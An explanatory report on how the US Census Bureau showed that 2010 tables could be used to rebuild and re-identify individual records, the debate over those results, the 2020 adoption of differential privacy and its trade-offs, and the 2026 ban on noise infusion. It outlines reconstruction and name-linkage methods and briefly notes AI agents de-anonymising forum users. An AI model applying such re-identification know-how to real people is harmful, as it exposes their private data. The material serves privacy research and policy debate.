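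Withholding more figures helps less than one might expect. If the agency also withholds the rows for men and for women, eight solutions fit the remaining figures, but the same four people appear in all eight. An attacker can therefore be certain about those four people without knowing which solution is right.

### How the Bureau had protected the tables

In 1990 the Bureau replaced suppression in the population census with swapping, which exchanges the records of households in different places. It gave up suppression because users disliked the gaps and they did not fully prevent re-identification. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2023) describes the version of swapping used in 2010. Households in small blocks, and those that differed from their neighbours, had a higher chance of selection. The Bureau paired each selected household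 with a nearby one that had the same number of people and adults, then exchanged their records. Every block kept its exact population and voting-age population, while the other characteristics moved with the households. The Bureau kept the swap rate and its definition of "nearby" secret.

Because of the swapping, anyone who saw a count of one could doubt it, since the household might live elsewhere. The Bureau relied on this doubt when it published tables for single census blocks, which had 29 residents on average and sometimes only one. It would never have released the swapped records themselves. Its public microdata was a 10% sample, with the usual minimum of 100,000 people per area. Reviewers judged each product by the rules for its type, and the rules for tables were looser because everyone assumed that combining people's data protected them. The Bureau's policy committee, DSEP, approved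 the 2010 products with misgivings, noting that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real".

### Rebuilding the records

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, by Abowd, Adams and colleagues, is the final account of the Bureau's experiment. The researchers used 34 tables containing about 5 billion of the 150 billion statistics. The tables for blocks count residents by sex, age group, race, Hispanic ethnicity and combinations of these. The tables for census tracts, which are larger than blocks, give age in single years.

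The method is the same as in the invented block. Each resident is a record whose sex, age, race and ethnicity are unknown. Each published count is an equation, because the number of records that fit its description must equal the count. Commercial optimisation software then searches for a set of records that satisfies all the equations for an area.

Two of the tables together give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age groups in every block, so the software only has to work out each person's race, ethnicity and exact age within the group. For example, a block in Alabama had 16 residents, 12 Black and four white, none of them Hispanic. Other tables divided the Black and white residents by sex and age group, and only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

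For each block, the researchers also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution existed for sex, age group, race and ethnicity. An outsider can do the same calculation from public tables and so know for certain that the rebuilt records for these blocks are identical to those in the Bureau's swapped file.

Swapping had changed that file only slightly. When the researchers compared the rebuilt records with people's original responses, 91.9% agreed on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where swapping was heaviest, 74.0% agreed. Exact ages were much less reliable, and only 46.6% of records agreed when the comparison included them.

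### Putting names to the records

A reconstructed record has no name. To add one, an attacker needs a list of names with addresses, sexes and birth dates. The researchers tried two such lists. They assembled the first from commercial data that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. It was a poor match for the census, with only 37% of its usable entries agreeing on a person's block, sex and age group. They took the second directly from the census responses, leaving out race and ethnicity, to imitate a very well-informed attacker.

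For each named person on a list, a program searched for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, or the same age group if no exact age matched. If it found one, it assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the person. The researchers then checked the result against the person's own census response, which an outside attacker could not do.

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) summarises earlier figures that the Bureau gave in court in 2021. Of the rebuilt records, 46.48% matched someone on the block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. The commercial list supplied names for 45% of the records, and 38% of those matches were correct, or about 17% of the population (52 million people). The Bureau estimated that an accurate list would raise this to 179 million, or 58%. The final paper reports higher numbers,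 with 68.5 million correct matches using the commercial list and 208.5 million using the census list.

### Whether guessing does as well

Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks, drew random combinations of age and sex, and found that 52.6% matched someone on the block. Because neighbours tend to be alike, giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48%.

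The comparison with random guessing is less damaging than it looks, because several guesses can match the same person. On a block with one 40-year-old woman, every guess of "woman, 40" counts as a success. Abowd, Adams and colleagues instead let each real person match only one record. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time, whereas the Bureau's early match rate was just over 20%, even though its matches also had to agree on race and ethnicity.

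Still, the demand for a baseline was right, and the final paper includes two. In both, the guesser knows each block's sexes and age groups but not who has which race and ethnicity. One guesser assigns everyone the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity, and the other guesses at random, in proportion to how common each combination is there. The table shows how often each method was right when it found a match.

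| People and attacker's list | Rebuilt records | Most common | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census list | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unusual and unique, commercial list | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unusual and unique, census list | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, the critics were right. With the commercial list, someone who guessed the most common combination for everyone would have been right about 76.3 million people, more than the 68.5 million from the reconstruction. The Bureau's headline totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the tables revealed.

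The lower half of the table covers people who differ from the most common race or ethnicity on their block, are the only person there of their sex and age group, and live on a block with just one solution. Guessing almost always fails for them, but the reconstruction is nearly always right. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" every time is right for 90% of residents but wrong for the Asian resident, the only one whose race can't be guessed from the block's majority.

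This comparison also gives a workable way to handle inferential disclosure. Abowd, Adams and colleagues count a conclusion as a breach only if the attacker could not have drawn it without the person's own response. Under this standard, an attacker can guess that a resident of Lincoln County, West Virginia, is white without committing a breach, because 96.7% of the population is white. Learning the race of the only woman in her age group on a block is a breach, because there would be no record to match without her response.

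The paper's abstract applies the 95% figure to 3.4 million people, but that is the size of the whole group. With the census list, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. The commercial figure covers only people whom the list placed on the correct block, and an attacker would not know who they were. The paper also used the confidential responses to decide who was unusual, but an attacker would have to rely on rebuilt records that swapping might have altered. The 95% figure is therefore a better guide to what a landlord or relative could learn about someone they already know than to what a stranger could do with a purchased list.

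Ruggles and Van Riper had another reason to suspect that the matches were due to chance. In an early test, the Bureau swapped half of all households and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The final paper, with its stricter matching, shows a much larger effect. When the researchers swapped 5% of households, 46.8% of rebuilt records agreed with the original responses on exact age and the other details, and when they swapped 50%, only 32.7% did. That drop is hard to explain if most matches were luck. Even at 50%, the attack was right about more than three-quarters of the unusual and unique people for whom it found a match, and such heavy swapping seriously damaged the statistics.

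### Whether a rebuilt record identifies anyone

Other critics questioned whether reconstruction amounts to re-identification. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had picked one of these reconstructions, so its matches proved little unless it could show that the reconstruction was unique or that most reconstructions agreed.

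That request was fair, and calculating how much solutions can differ meets most of it. Exact ages often vary between solutions, but race and ethnicity do not vary in 70% of blocks. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), a reply from the Bureau's side, says that Muralidhar's own reconstruction left out important tables. Leaving out tables makes more solutions possible.

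In *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023), Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argued that properly applied disclosure control includes suppression, which would prevent anyone from linking a reconstructed record to a person. Jarmin and colleagues replied that the 2010 tables had no suppression. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a different set of tables, with suppression, would have been safe. The invented block of seven people suggests that suppression alone can't be relied on.

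In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) objected to measuring privacy by the share of records rebuilt correctly. He had a point, because if all ten residents of a block are white and non-Hispanic, the block total already reveals everyone's race, and rebuilding their records perfectly reveals nothing more about it. Francis asked the Bureau to identify cases in which re-identification revealed substantially more than the tables were supposed to reveal statistically, and unusual and unique people are such cases.

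An attacker also doesn't need to rebuild every record correctly, as long as they can tell which ones to trust. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, showed how to do this even when many solutions fit the published statistics. Their program reconstructs the data many times from random starting guesses, then ranks the records by how often they appear. The top-ranked records were likely to be real, and the method clearly outperformed guesses based only on knowledge of the wider population. This weakens Ruggles and Van Riper's claim that an intruder could never tell which inferences were true. Keller and Abowd (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Does Compromise Confidentiality*, welcomed the study as a compelling answer to the question of how risky it is to publish many statistics from one source.

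The critics have a stronger argument about actual harm. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's responses from decennial census data. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks only basic questions, and that an intruder could often get the answers more easily from voter rolls or property records. Abowd, Adams and colleagues reply that other 2010 tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. That is plausible, since the same arithmetic applies, but they did not try to expose such facts this way.

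The experiment establishes that the Bureau's rules for microdata and for tables contradicted each other. The Bureau had refused to publish the swapped records as microdata because it judged them too risky, yet it published tables from which anyone could rebuild almost the same file. Either the microdata rules were far too strict or the table rules were far too loose, and the results for unusual people support the second explanation.

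### What reviewers of single tables could not see

None of the 34 tables would have alarmed a reviewer who looked at it alone. One counts each block's residents by race, and another counts its adults by race. An earlier reconstruction used only the other 32 tables, which had a single solution for blocks containing 82.9 million people. Adding these two, neither of which contains individual records, raised that number by 14.3 million, to 97.2 million. A reviewer could have discovered this only by solving the equations for all the tables together, and would have had to solve them again for every later release.

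The danger also grows after publication. Dinur and Nissim proved their theorem in 2003, but Abowd and Hawes say that the computing power and software for an attack on this scale appeared only later in that decade. Lists of names then improved, and the commercial and government data available in 2020 were more accurate than those available in 2010. The Bureau has since published the code for rebuilding all 308,745,538 records from the public tables, so an attacker no longer has to write it.

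The US National Institutes of Health had a similar problem in 2008. It had let researchers publish how common thousands of genetic variants were among a study's participants, because it assumed these totals were anonymous. Then biostatisticians showed that someone who had a person's genome could tell from the totals whether that person had taken part. Within weeks, the agency restricted access to the totals unless participants had consented to publication. The Census Bureau could not do the same with its tables, because people had been downloading them for years.

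After seeing the reconstruction, DSEP decided that the 2020 census needed stronger protection, and the Bureau turned to differential privacy, which limits the total risk from all the tables together. Lin and Slavković argue that older protections worked partly because data systems were slow and fragmented and computation was expensive. They write that AI "stress-tests prior paradigms" by automating the linking and reconstruction that once took specialists. Their article is a perspective rather than an experiment, but AI agents have identified Hacker News users at low cost, which supports their claim about linking.

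## Differential privacy in the 2020 Census

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. It applies to the method of publishing, not to a particular table. Cynthia Dwork and three other cryptographers defined it in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim proved that enough accurate answers to queries about a database reveal its contents.

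### What epsilon measures

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, set out the definition behind the US Census Bureau's system. Let x be the confidential records and x′ the same records with one person's answers changed. M is the publishing method, which must involve some randomness, and E is any set of possible results. In its simplest form, M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every x, x′ and E,

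P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E).

Under differential privacy, changing one person's answers can make any published result at most e^ε times more or less likely, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. If ε is zero, the results do not depend on the records at all, so they protect privacy completely but have no statistical use.

Suppose a town has 40 widowed residents, and the agency adds Laplace noise to that count. Laplace noise is a random error centred on zero, with large errors exponentially rarer than small ones. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise with a scale of 1/ε satisfies ε-differential privacy.

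| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (standard deviation) | 1.4 | 14 |
| Range that contains 95% of possible published counts | 37 to 43 | 10 to 70 |
| Largest change in a result's probability (e^ε) | 2.72 times | 1.11 times |
| Most that an attacker who starts at 50% can learn | 73% | 52% |

The last row is for an attacker who knows the marital status of everyone in town except Ann. They know the true count is 39 or 40 and think both are equally likely. At an ε of 0.1, they learn almost nothing about Ann, but town officials can't tell whether the town has 10 widowed residents or 70.

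The definition, like the reconstruction study's test for a breach, covers what people can learn about Ann because she answered, not what they could have learned anyway. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* illustrates this with a study of 187,866 American men, begun in 1952, that linked smoking to lung cancer. An insurer can use the results to charge a smoker born in the 1980s more. That may harm him, but differential privacy allows such inferences because the study can't have included his record.

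### Adding up the losses

Differential privacy also has a rule for combining releases, called composition. If an agency publishes one table with a budget of ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy the definition with a budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The agency can therefore set a total budget and divide it among its releases.

Averaging, which defeated TableBuilder's noise, is still possible under the rule, but each answer adds to the total ε. Suppose a user asks for the number of widowed residents 100 times, and the system adds new noise with an ε of 0.1 each time. The average of the answers has a typical error of 1.4, the same as a single answer with an ε of 1, but the 100 answers together use an ε of 10. A system with a total budget of 1 would have stopped after the tenth answer.

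Differential privacy also protects against differencing, in which someone subtracts one published table from another to learn about the few people counted in only one of them. The privacy losses from all the tables add up to a total that limits what any combination of them can reveal about a person, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess which two tables someone might subtract. Suppression has no such rule, so one release can expose figures withheld from another.

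Nobody can weaken differential privacy's protection by doing further calculations on the published figures, however much computing power they have. An agency can also publish its program and settings, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret. The Census Bureau could not do this with swapping, because it had to keep the swap rate secret.

### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm first counts people at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. The most detailed counts divide each area's residents into 2,016 types by voting age, Hispanic ethnicity, race, and whether they live in a household or in one of seven kinds of institution or group housing. For the 5.9 million blocks that could have residents, there are nearly 12 billion counts, most of them zero. The algorithm then adds noise to every count.

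The algorithm then looks for non-negative whole numbers that fit the noisy national counts as closely as possible. It fixes those numbers, does the same for the states so that their counts add up to the national ones, and continues down to the blocks. The result is an artificial file with one record per person, from which the Bureau's existing software makes the tables. Starting with the blocks and adding them up would have been simpler, but the errors would have accumulated in the larger areas.

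The noise roughly follows a bell curve, and the Bureau measures its budget in a related unit, ρ (rho), which also adds up across releases. The variance of the noise in a count is 1 divided by the ρ allocated to it. In the final settings, the Bureau allocated a ρ of about 0.21 to county populations, for a typical error of 2.2 people, and about 0.10 to each detailed block count, for a typical error of 3.2. An error of that size is trivial for a county but can exceed the size of a group of residents on a block.

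The Bureau left three kinds of figures exact: each state's population, each block's number of housing units, and each block's number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. State populations determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and the Bureau treats the other two as public information. The Bureau now added noise to block populations, which swapping had kept exact. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains that exact block populations had helped the reconstruction, because an attacker knew how many records to look for on each block.

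The privacy guarantee does not cover figures published exactly, and the published privacy budget does not account for them. This is one reason to be careful with claims about the system as a whole. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the system's effects on redistricting, calls its overall guarantees "poorly understood".

The ban on negative numbers causes a different problem by pushing small populations up and large ones down across the country. Suppose a county has four blocks with 0, 0, 0 and 100 residents, and the noisy counts are −3, 2, 4 and 99. The program can't publish −3 people, and the blocks must add up to the county's 100. One of the closest solutions is 0, 0, 2 and 98, which adds two residents to an empty block and takes two from the populated one. When the Bureau ran the program on 2010 data, the median result for an empty block was two residents.

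Abowd and colleagues attribute this bias to the requirement for a file of artificial people, since the noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it. They are correct, but the published tables contain both the noise and the bias. In 2023, after requests from researchers, the Bureau also released the noisy counts it had before making the corrections.

### How the Bureau arrived at 19.61

The Bureau adjusted the program using 2010 data, because settings chosen to suit the 2020 responses would have revealed something about those responses. It published the results as demonstration files, which users could compare with the original 2010 tables. The budgets below come mainly from the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by an expert panel.

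| Date | Total ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 (a test census in Rhode Island) | 0.25 | Too noisy to be useful |
| October 2019 | 6 | Large errors for small places and groups |
| November 2020 | 4.5 | Many users still found the errors too large |
| April 2021 | 12.2 | Met the target for redistricting, but tribal areas got worse |
| June 2021 (final settings) | 19.61 | Used for the 2020 redistricting file |

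The Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase* attributed the problems raised in complaints about the November 2020 file to the privacy-loss budget, which the Bureau had kept fixed while improving the program. Staff then required that, in areas of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population be within five percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. They looked for the smallest budget that would meet this accuracy target, and used more than 600 full runs of the program to tune the settings.

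The April 2021 file met the target, but users found it less accurate for tribal lands than before. They also complained about bias between small and large places, and between diverse and less diverse ones. In June, the Bureau's policy committee, DSEP, chose a final privacy-loss budget of 17.14 for the tables on people and 2.47 for those on housing. The Census Bureau (2021) said some users had wanted nearly perfect figures for blocks, but it refused because the system could not have protected anyone if it had provided them.

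Although the total budget rose, the amount allocated to blocks fell. In April, blocks received about half the budget for people, measured in ρ. In the final settings, they received 4% of a budget more than twice as large, or about a fifth of the earlier amount. This better protected information about which block someone lives in, while figures for larger areas became more accurate.

Tribal areas often cross county and state lines, so the program would ordinarily have had to add up noisy counts from many smaller areas to get their populations. The Bureau instead gave them their own branch of the geographic hierarchy in each state that has any. It used nearly a third of the privacy-loss budget for data on people to divide state populations between tribal areas and everywhere else.

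The next file, which had more detail on age and households, needed its own privacy budget. The Census Bureau could not improve some of the file's figures much because of choices it had already made for the redistricting file. By 2023, the combined ε for the two files was 53.

### What a factor of 328 million means

For the adopted budget of 19.61, e^ε is about 328 million, and for the tables on people alone it is about 28 million. Taken literally, even the smaller limit would let an attacker go from a one-in-a-million suspicion to 97% certainty, so the guarantee by itself ensures very little privacy. The National Academies noted that it is hard to know how much protection such high values provide in practice.

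The number, however, is an upper bound on privacy loss rather than a prediction of it. It is calculated for an attacker who knows every other record in the country, and the Bureau chose it so that the chance of a greater loss is at most one in ten billion. Adding the separate budgets for people and housing also overstates the loss. For the April 2021 file, the sum was 12.2, but a more accurate method gave 11.14.

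Because the noise is close to a bell curve, we can calculate a typical result as well as an extreme one. Suppose the same attacker must choose between two possible records for the last person, which differ in everything, including the state. The noisy counts of people would typically multiply the odds on the true record by about 13, raising the attacker's confidence in it from 50% to 93%. A neighbour who knows everyone else's records and the person's address, but not their race, would learn nothing from the noisy population totals. The remaining counts used about 40% of the budget and would typically multiply the odds by at most 2.8, raising the neighbour's confidence from 50% to 74%. These results are much less alarming than a factor of 28 million, but they are still a real loss of privacy, and the later file added to it.

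The Bureau used a list of names taken from the census itself to repeat its re-identification attack on 2010 data protected in three ways. Real attackers have less information than this. The table shows the results from *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* and how much each protection damaged the statistics.

| | 2010 swapping | Heavier swapping | Differential privacy |
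|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | 75.5% | 46.6% | 27.4% |
| Correct matches among unique people not of their block's main race or ethnicity | 81.4% | 33.4% | 24.0% |
| Average error in a county's number of children | 0 | 256 | 10 |
| Average error in a county's number of people aged 65 or over | secret | 431 | 13 |

The second row matters most because it covers the people whom the reconstruction exposed. Proportional guessing was right about 20% of the time for a similar group, so 24% is only slightly better than chance. The heavier swapping was less safe and far less accurate. But the Bureau designed both alternatives and tried only one version of each in this comparison. The attack also doesn't test protection against methods that nobody has invented yet. A mathematical guarantee should help most against those methods, but at this budget the guarantee is weak.

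### What the noise did to the figures

In tests on 2010 data, the average error in total population was just under two people for counties and tracts, and about five for blocks, which have roughly 50 residents. Errors in neighbouring blocks tend to cancel when someone combines the blocks into a district.

Redistricting was the most disputed use. The National Academies cite Kenny and colleagues (2021) on inaccuracies in the redistricting file. Abowd and colleagues reported that the final settings met the five-point target for congressional and state legislative districts, and for all 73 examples from the Department of Justice, many of which had few residents. Where a minority made up close to half of a district, the figures changed by only a few people and were as likely to move above 50% as below it. That rules out a consistent bias in those plans, though it would do little to reassure voters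 in a district that noise moved across the 50% line.

Population errors could cause small towns to lose or gain money. According to the National Academies, about 5% of places with 500 or fewer people had population errors of at least 5%. Tennessee towns receive about $115 in shared tax revenue per resident. The panel equated a 5% error with 25 people and estimated the losses or gains at $2,000 to $3,000 or more, but 5% is 25 people only in a town of 500. In a village of 60, it is three people, or about $345.

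The effects were more serious for small groups within small places. At a 2022 workshop, the rural demographer Mueller compared demonstration data with the original 2010 tables. In a large share of the most rural counties, the number of Black, Hispanic or Native American residents differed by 10% or more. Health researchers found that COVID-19 rates by race also changed substantially, especially in rural counties, which could misdirect scarce medical help. In northern Virginia, planners judged household sizes from the redistricting file unusable for 503 of their 1,415 traffic zones. The data for New York City's neighbourhoods, which have about 40,000 people each, were little affected.

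The program added noise to the population and housing data separately, so dividing one count by the other could give absurd household sizes. The Bureau had warned users not to do this. It produced better figures for the later file by adding household size to the housing records before it applied the noise.

Defenders of the system point out that every census misses some people and counts others twice. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* calls the added error in town populations "trivial" by comparison. That is reasonable for towns' total populations, but the same can't be assumed for the number of Hispanic residents in a remote county. Swapping had also altered the published 2010 figures on race, so some of the differences from 2010 that users blamed on differential privacy may have been errors in the old data.

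Users also got the data later and in less detail. The Bureau published the main file on age and households in May 2023, more than three years after census day. The equivalent file for the previous census came out in 2011, less than 17 months after census day. The number of block-level tables fell from 73 to 36. The National Academies blamed the delay mainly on the Bureau's late decision to use an untested method without a backup plan. They supported the aim of stronger protection, but their appendix on the method concluded that "the case for it has not been made".

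### Alabama's lawsuit and the argument about trust

Alabama challenged the new system in federal court in 2021. The case was dismissed that September, a month after the Bureau released the redistricting data, and the method stayed in place. boyd and Sarathy (2026), in *Differential Perspectives*, report that the same lawyers and experts also brought a case for the Fair Lines America Foundation, seeking records on how the Bureau had counted people in group quarters, and that differential privacy became a central issue. They describe this as a later case, but according to Abowd (2021), in *Declaration of John M. Abowd*, the Bureau had already handed over records in it by May 2021. The Bureau refused to release state-by-state numbers of people it had added to group quarters by estimation, saying the confidentiality law forbade it.

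boyd and Sarathy think the dispute was about more than technique. One of them spent four years among people who make and use census data and conducted 47 interviews, while the other worked on open-source software for differential privacy. In 2018 the Bureau asked users which figures they needed and what they calculated from them. Its scientists expected users to welcome the openness and help with the design. Instead, "all hell broke loose". Many users could not believe that the Bureau meant to alter the data it had collected.

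The Bureau had altered published census data for decades, but it later admitted that it had explained this badly. Its engineers thought they were replacing secret, unmeasured error with public, measurable error, while many users thought the Bureau was replacing true numbers with false ones. The two groups also measured error differently, because staff could compare the new figures with the confidential records, while outsiders could compare them only with published tables already altered by swapping. boyd and Sarathy argue that the legitimacy of the census depends on a "statistical imaginary", a shared picture of what its numbers are, and that the new method destroyed this picture. They doubt that better communication alone can restore it.

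This explains much of the anger, but not all. A rural demographer who fully understood swapping could still object to a 10% change in the number of Native American residents. Differential privacy also had supporters outside the Bureau. The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2025), a civil rights organisation, defends it as "a proven statistical technique" for protecting everyone in the census.

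### Who chooses the risk

Differential privacy lets an agency measure its total risk across releases, which none of the older methods allows. The agency still has to decide how much risk to accept, and whether to use the privacy budget for tribal populations, school districts or the ages of prisoners. Those choices can't be settled mathematically, because they benefit some people at the expense of others.

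At a meeting of statisticians in August 2026, Nick Hart, head of the non-profit Data Foundation, called epsilon "one of those masked decisions", a policy choice that had passed for a technical one. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau, who chaired the session, agreed that the balance is "inherently a policy decision". By then the Commerce Department had ordered the Bureau to stop adding noise to its statistics.

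The criticism is only partly fair. A policy committee chose the budget and announced it after a process that drew more than 1,200 comments. Abowd and colleagues wrote in 2022 that policymakers should set such values. But the committee was made up of the Bureau's own executives, and few people outside the Bureau could have said what an ε of 19.61 meant for them.

The Bureau first set targets for accuracy, then looked for the smallest privacy-loss budget (epsilon) that would meet them. It had no equivalent public target for risk, such as the highest acceptable chance that a neighbour could correctly infer the race of the only Asian resident on a block. With such a target, people who have never heard of epsilon could have argued about whether the protection was enough.

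## The 2026 ban on adding noise to US statistics

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, which limits the disclosure-protection methods available to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates the country's GDP. The order bans noise infusion, which the department defines as changing a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The department gives suppression and coarsening their usual meanings. The agencies must try coarsening first and may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

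The order covers every statistical product the two agencies disseminate. It exempts certain data they share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and paid work for other organisations that uses no data protected by the agencies' own confidentiality laws. A savings clause bars any interpretation of the policy that conflicts with the law. Title 13 therefore still prohibits the Census Bureau from publishing identifiable data, so the Bureau can't simply remove the noise and release the same tables.

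### What counts as noise

The order doesn't mention swapping, synthetic data or differential privacy by name. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board addressed them on July 31, when it updated DS025, the document that describes how the board works. According to Hart, the board counts swapping records or values as noise. The order's wording makes this debatable, since swapping moves real answers around and adds no random values. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, argued that swapping changes the values in protected records and that the Bureau had long classed it as noise. The Census Bureau (2021) described swapping as a way of injecting noise, but an older Department of Commerce standard lists swapping, synthetic data and noise infusion as separate techniques.

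Synthetic data is data that a statistical model generates to resemble real records. Under the board's decision, staff may still use it to fill in missing answers, model small areas, or let researchers test their code before someone runs it on the real records. They may not use it as the final protection for a published file, for example by replacing sensitive answers in the American Community Survey (ACS) with modelled ones.

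The board still allows some randomness. Ordinary rounding to the nearest 5 always turns a count of 7 into 5, while probabilistic rounding gives 5 with 60% probability and 10 with 40% probability, so the published figure is right on average. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that such methods are acceptable because they leave the underlying records intact. But the 2020 system didn't alter the original records either, since it added noise to counts. A better reason to treat rounding differently is that readers know a rounded count is less than 5 away from the true one, whereas the 2020 noise had no fixed limit. The Bureau's policy committee, DSEP, must still approve probabilistic rounding for each product, and the 2030 census can't use it at all.

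Research papers are exempt from the ban. The Census Bureau says that outside researchers in its secure data centres may still use noise, and so may its own employees in working papers, journal articles and conference talks, if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. The disclaimer doesn't change how accurate or safe a number is, so if noise makes a figure untrustworthy in an official table, it does so in a working paper too. The exemption lets a good deal of research continue, but it makes sense only if the order's purpose is to control what appears under the Bureau's name.

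### Protection that readers can see

The order gives no reason for the ban. Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer later said that indiscriminate use of noise had "undermined confidence in the department's products", according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). She did not respond when NPR, which reported the story, asked for examples. At the statisticians' meeting in August, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the order was meant to state bluntly that the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials also said that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. Jarosz and colleagues note that the officials supported their case with anecdotes but no research.

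Their best argument is that readers can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. This is a strong argument against swapping, because nobody who used the 2010 tables could tell how many households the Bureau had swapped, or which ones. The wrong ages in the Bureau's microdata went unnoticed for years for the same reason. If the Bureau had grouped everyone over 65 instead, researchers would have had less detail but would not have drawn false conclusions about widows.

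The argument is weaker against differential privacy, since the Bureau published the program and the size of the noise. A demographer can use these to calculate how wrong a 2020 count is likely to be, but a town clerk probably can't, and may reasonably prefer a range to a precise-looking number that is off by an unknown amount.

Visible protection also has a weakness that officials have yet to address. An attacker who sees a count of 5 and knows that the agency rounds to the nearest 5 can infer that the true count is between 3 and 7. If the attacker adds enough overlapping ranges like this to the equations for a reconstruction, only one solution may remain. Cook said that the law still prohibits publishing anything that would allow re-identification, including through reconstruction. The Bureau therefore has to meet the same standard without differential privacy, its only method of adding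 up such risks. Hart lists what will replace it as an unanswered question.

### Opponents and supporters

The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) and four other associations warned of "less privacy for our personal information, or less usable data, or both" in APDU's *Statement on Commerce's "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, expects releases to be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. He argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy in 2020 because, of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, it kept the data most useful.

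Some people who disliked the 2020 system also oppose the ban, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Their position is consistent, because they complained that noise distorted the figures for small places and small groups, and coarsening may remove those figures altogether. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. A demographer who objected to a 10% error in a county's count of Native American residents could now get no count for that county, or one that covers several counties.

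Critics also object to how the department issued the ban. It used an internal directive, which requires no public notice or comment period. The Bureau, by contrast, had spent years publishing trial files and collecting comments before it settled on the 2020 method.

The ban's main supporters outside the government are conservative groups. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America wrote in April that the government had taken real communities and "replaced them with statistical fiction", according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). The description fits some census blocks fairly well, since the 2020 program could put residents in empty ones. Another group, America First Legal, claimed in a lawsuit that differential privacy had shifted congressional seats towards Democratic states. That can't be true, because the Bureau added no noise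 to the state populations that determine the seats.

Opponents suspect that the ban is partly meant to help identify noncitizens. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families infers this in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), which quotes the Center for Renewing America as saying that, even with a citizenship question, nobody could "ascertain the status of individuals" if the Bureau kept using differential privacy. The quotation is alarming because it shows what an influential supporter wanted, and the group's founder, Russell Vought, now runs the White House budget office. But an outside group's statement doesn't establish what the department intended, and Title 13 prohibits publishing data that reveal an individual's status, with or without noise.

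### From protecting answers to dropping questions

In August, Talking Points Memo's *A New Draft Rule for the Census Seeks Sweeping Changes* (2026) revealed a draft rule that would exclude many noncitizens from the 2030 count and end the collection of race and ethnicity data. Jarosz and colleagues say the noise ban is used in the leaked documents as a pretext for dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. According to Georgetown, the Bureau's stated reasons are privacy concerns about "sensitive" information, lawsuits over differential privacy, and other legal issues, including a recent Supreme Court decision on voting rights.

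The Bureau published a revised proposal in September. This time officials argued that the census "should be colorblind", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NPR's and Talking Points Memo's reports on the published version don't mention the noise ban, so the evidence for a direct link comes mainly from the draft. Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) quotes the official subject headings for that part of the rule, which still include confidentiality and privacy. Comments were due by October 13.

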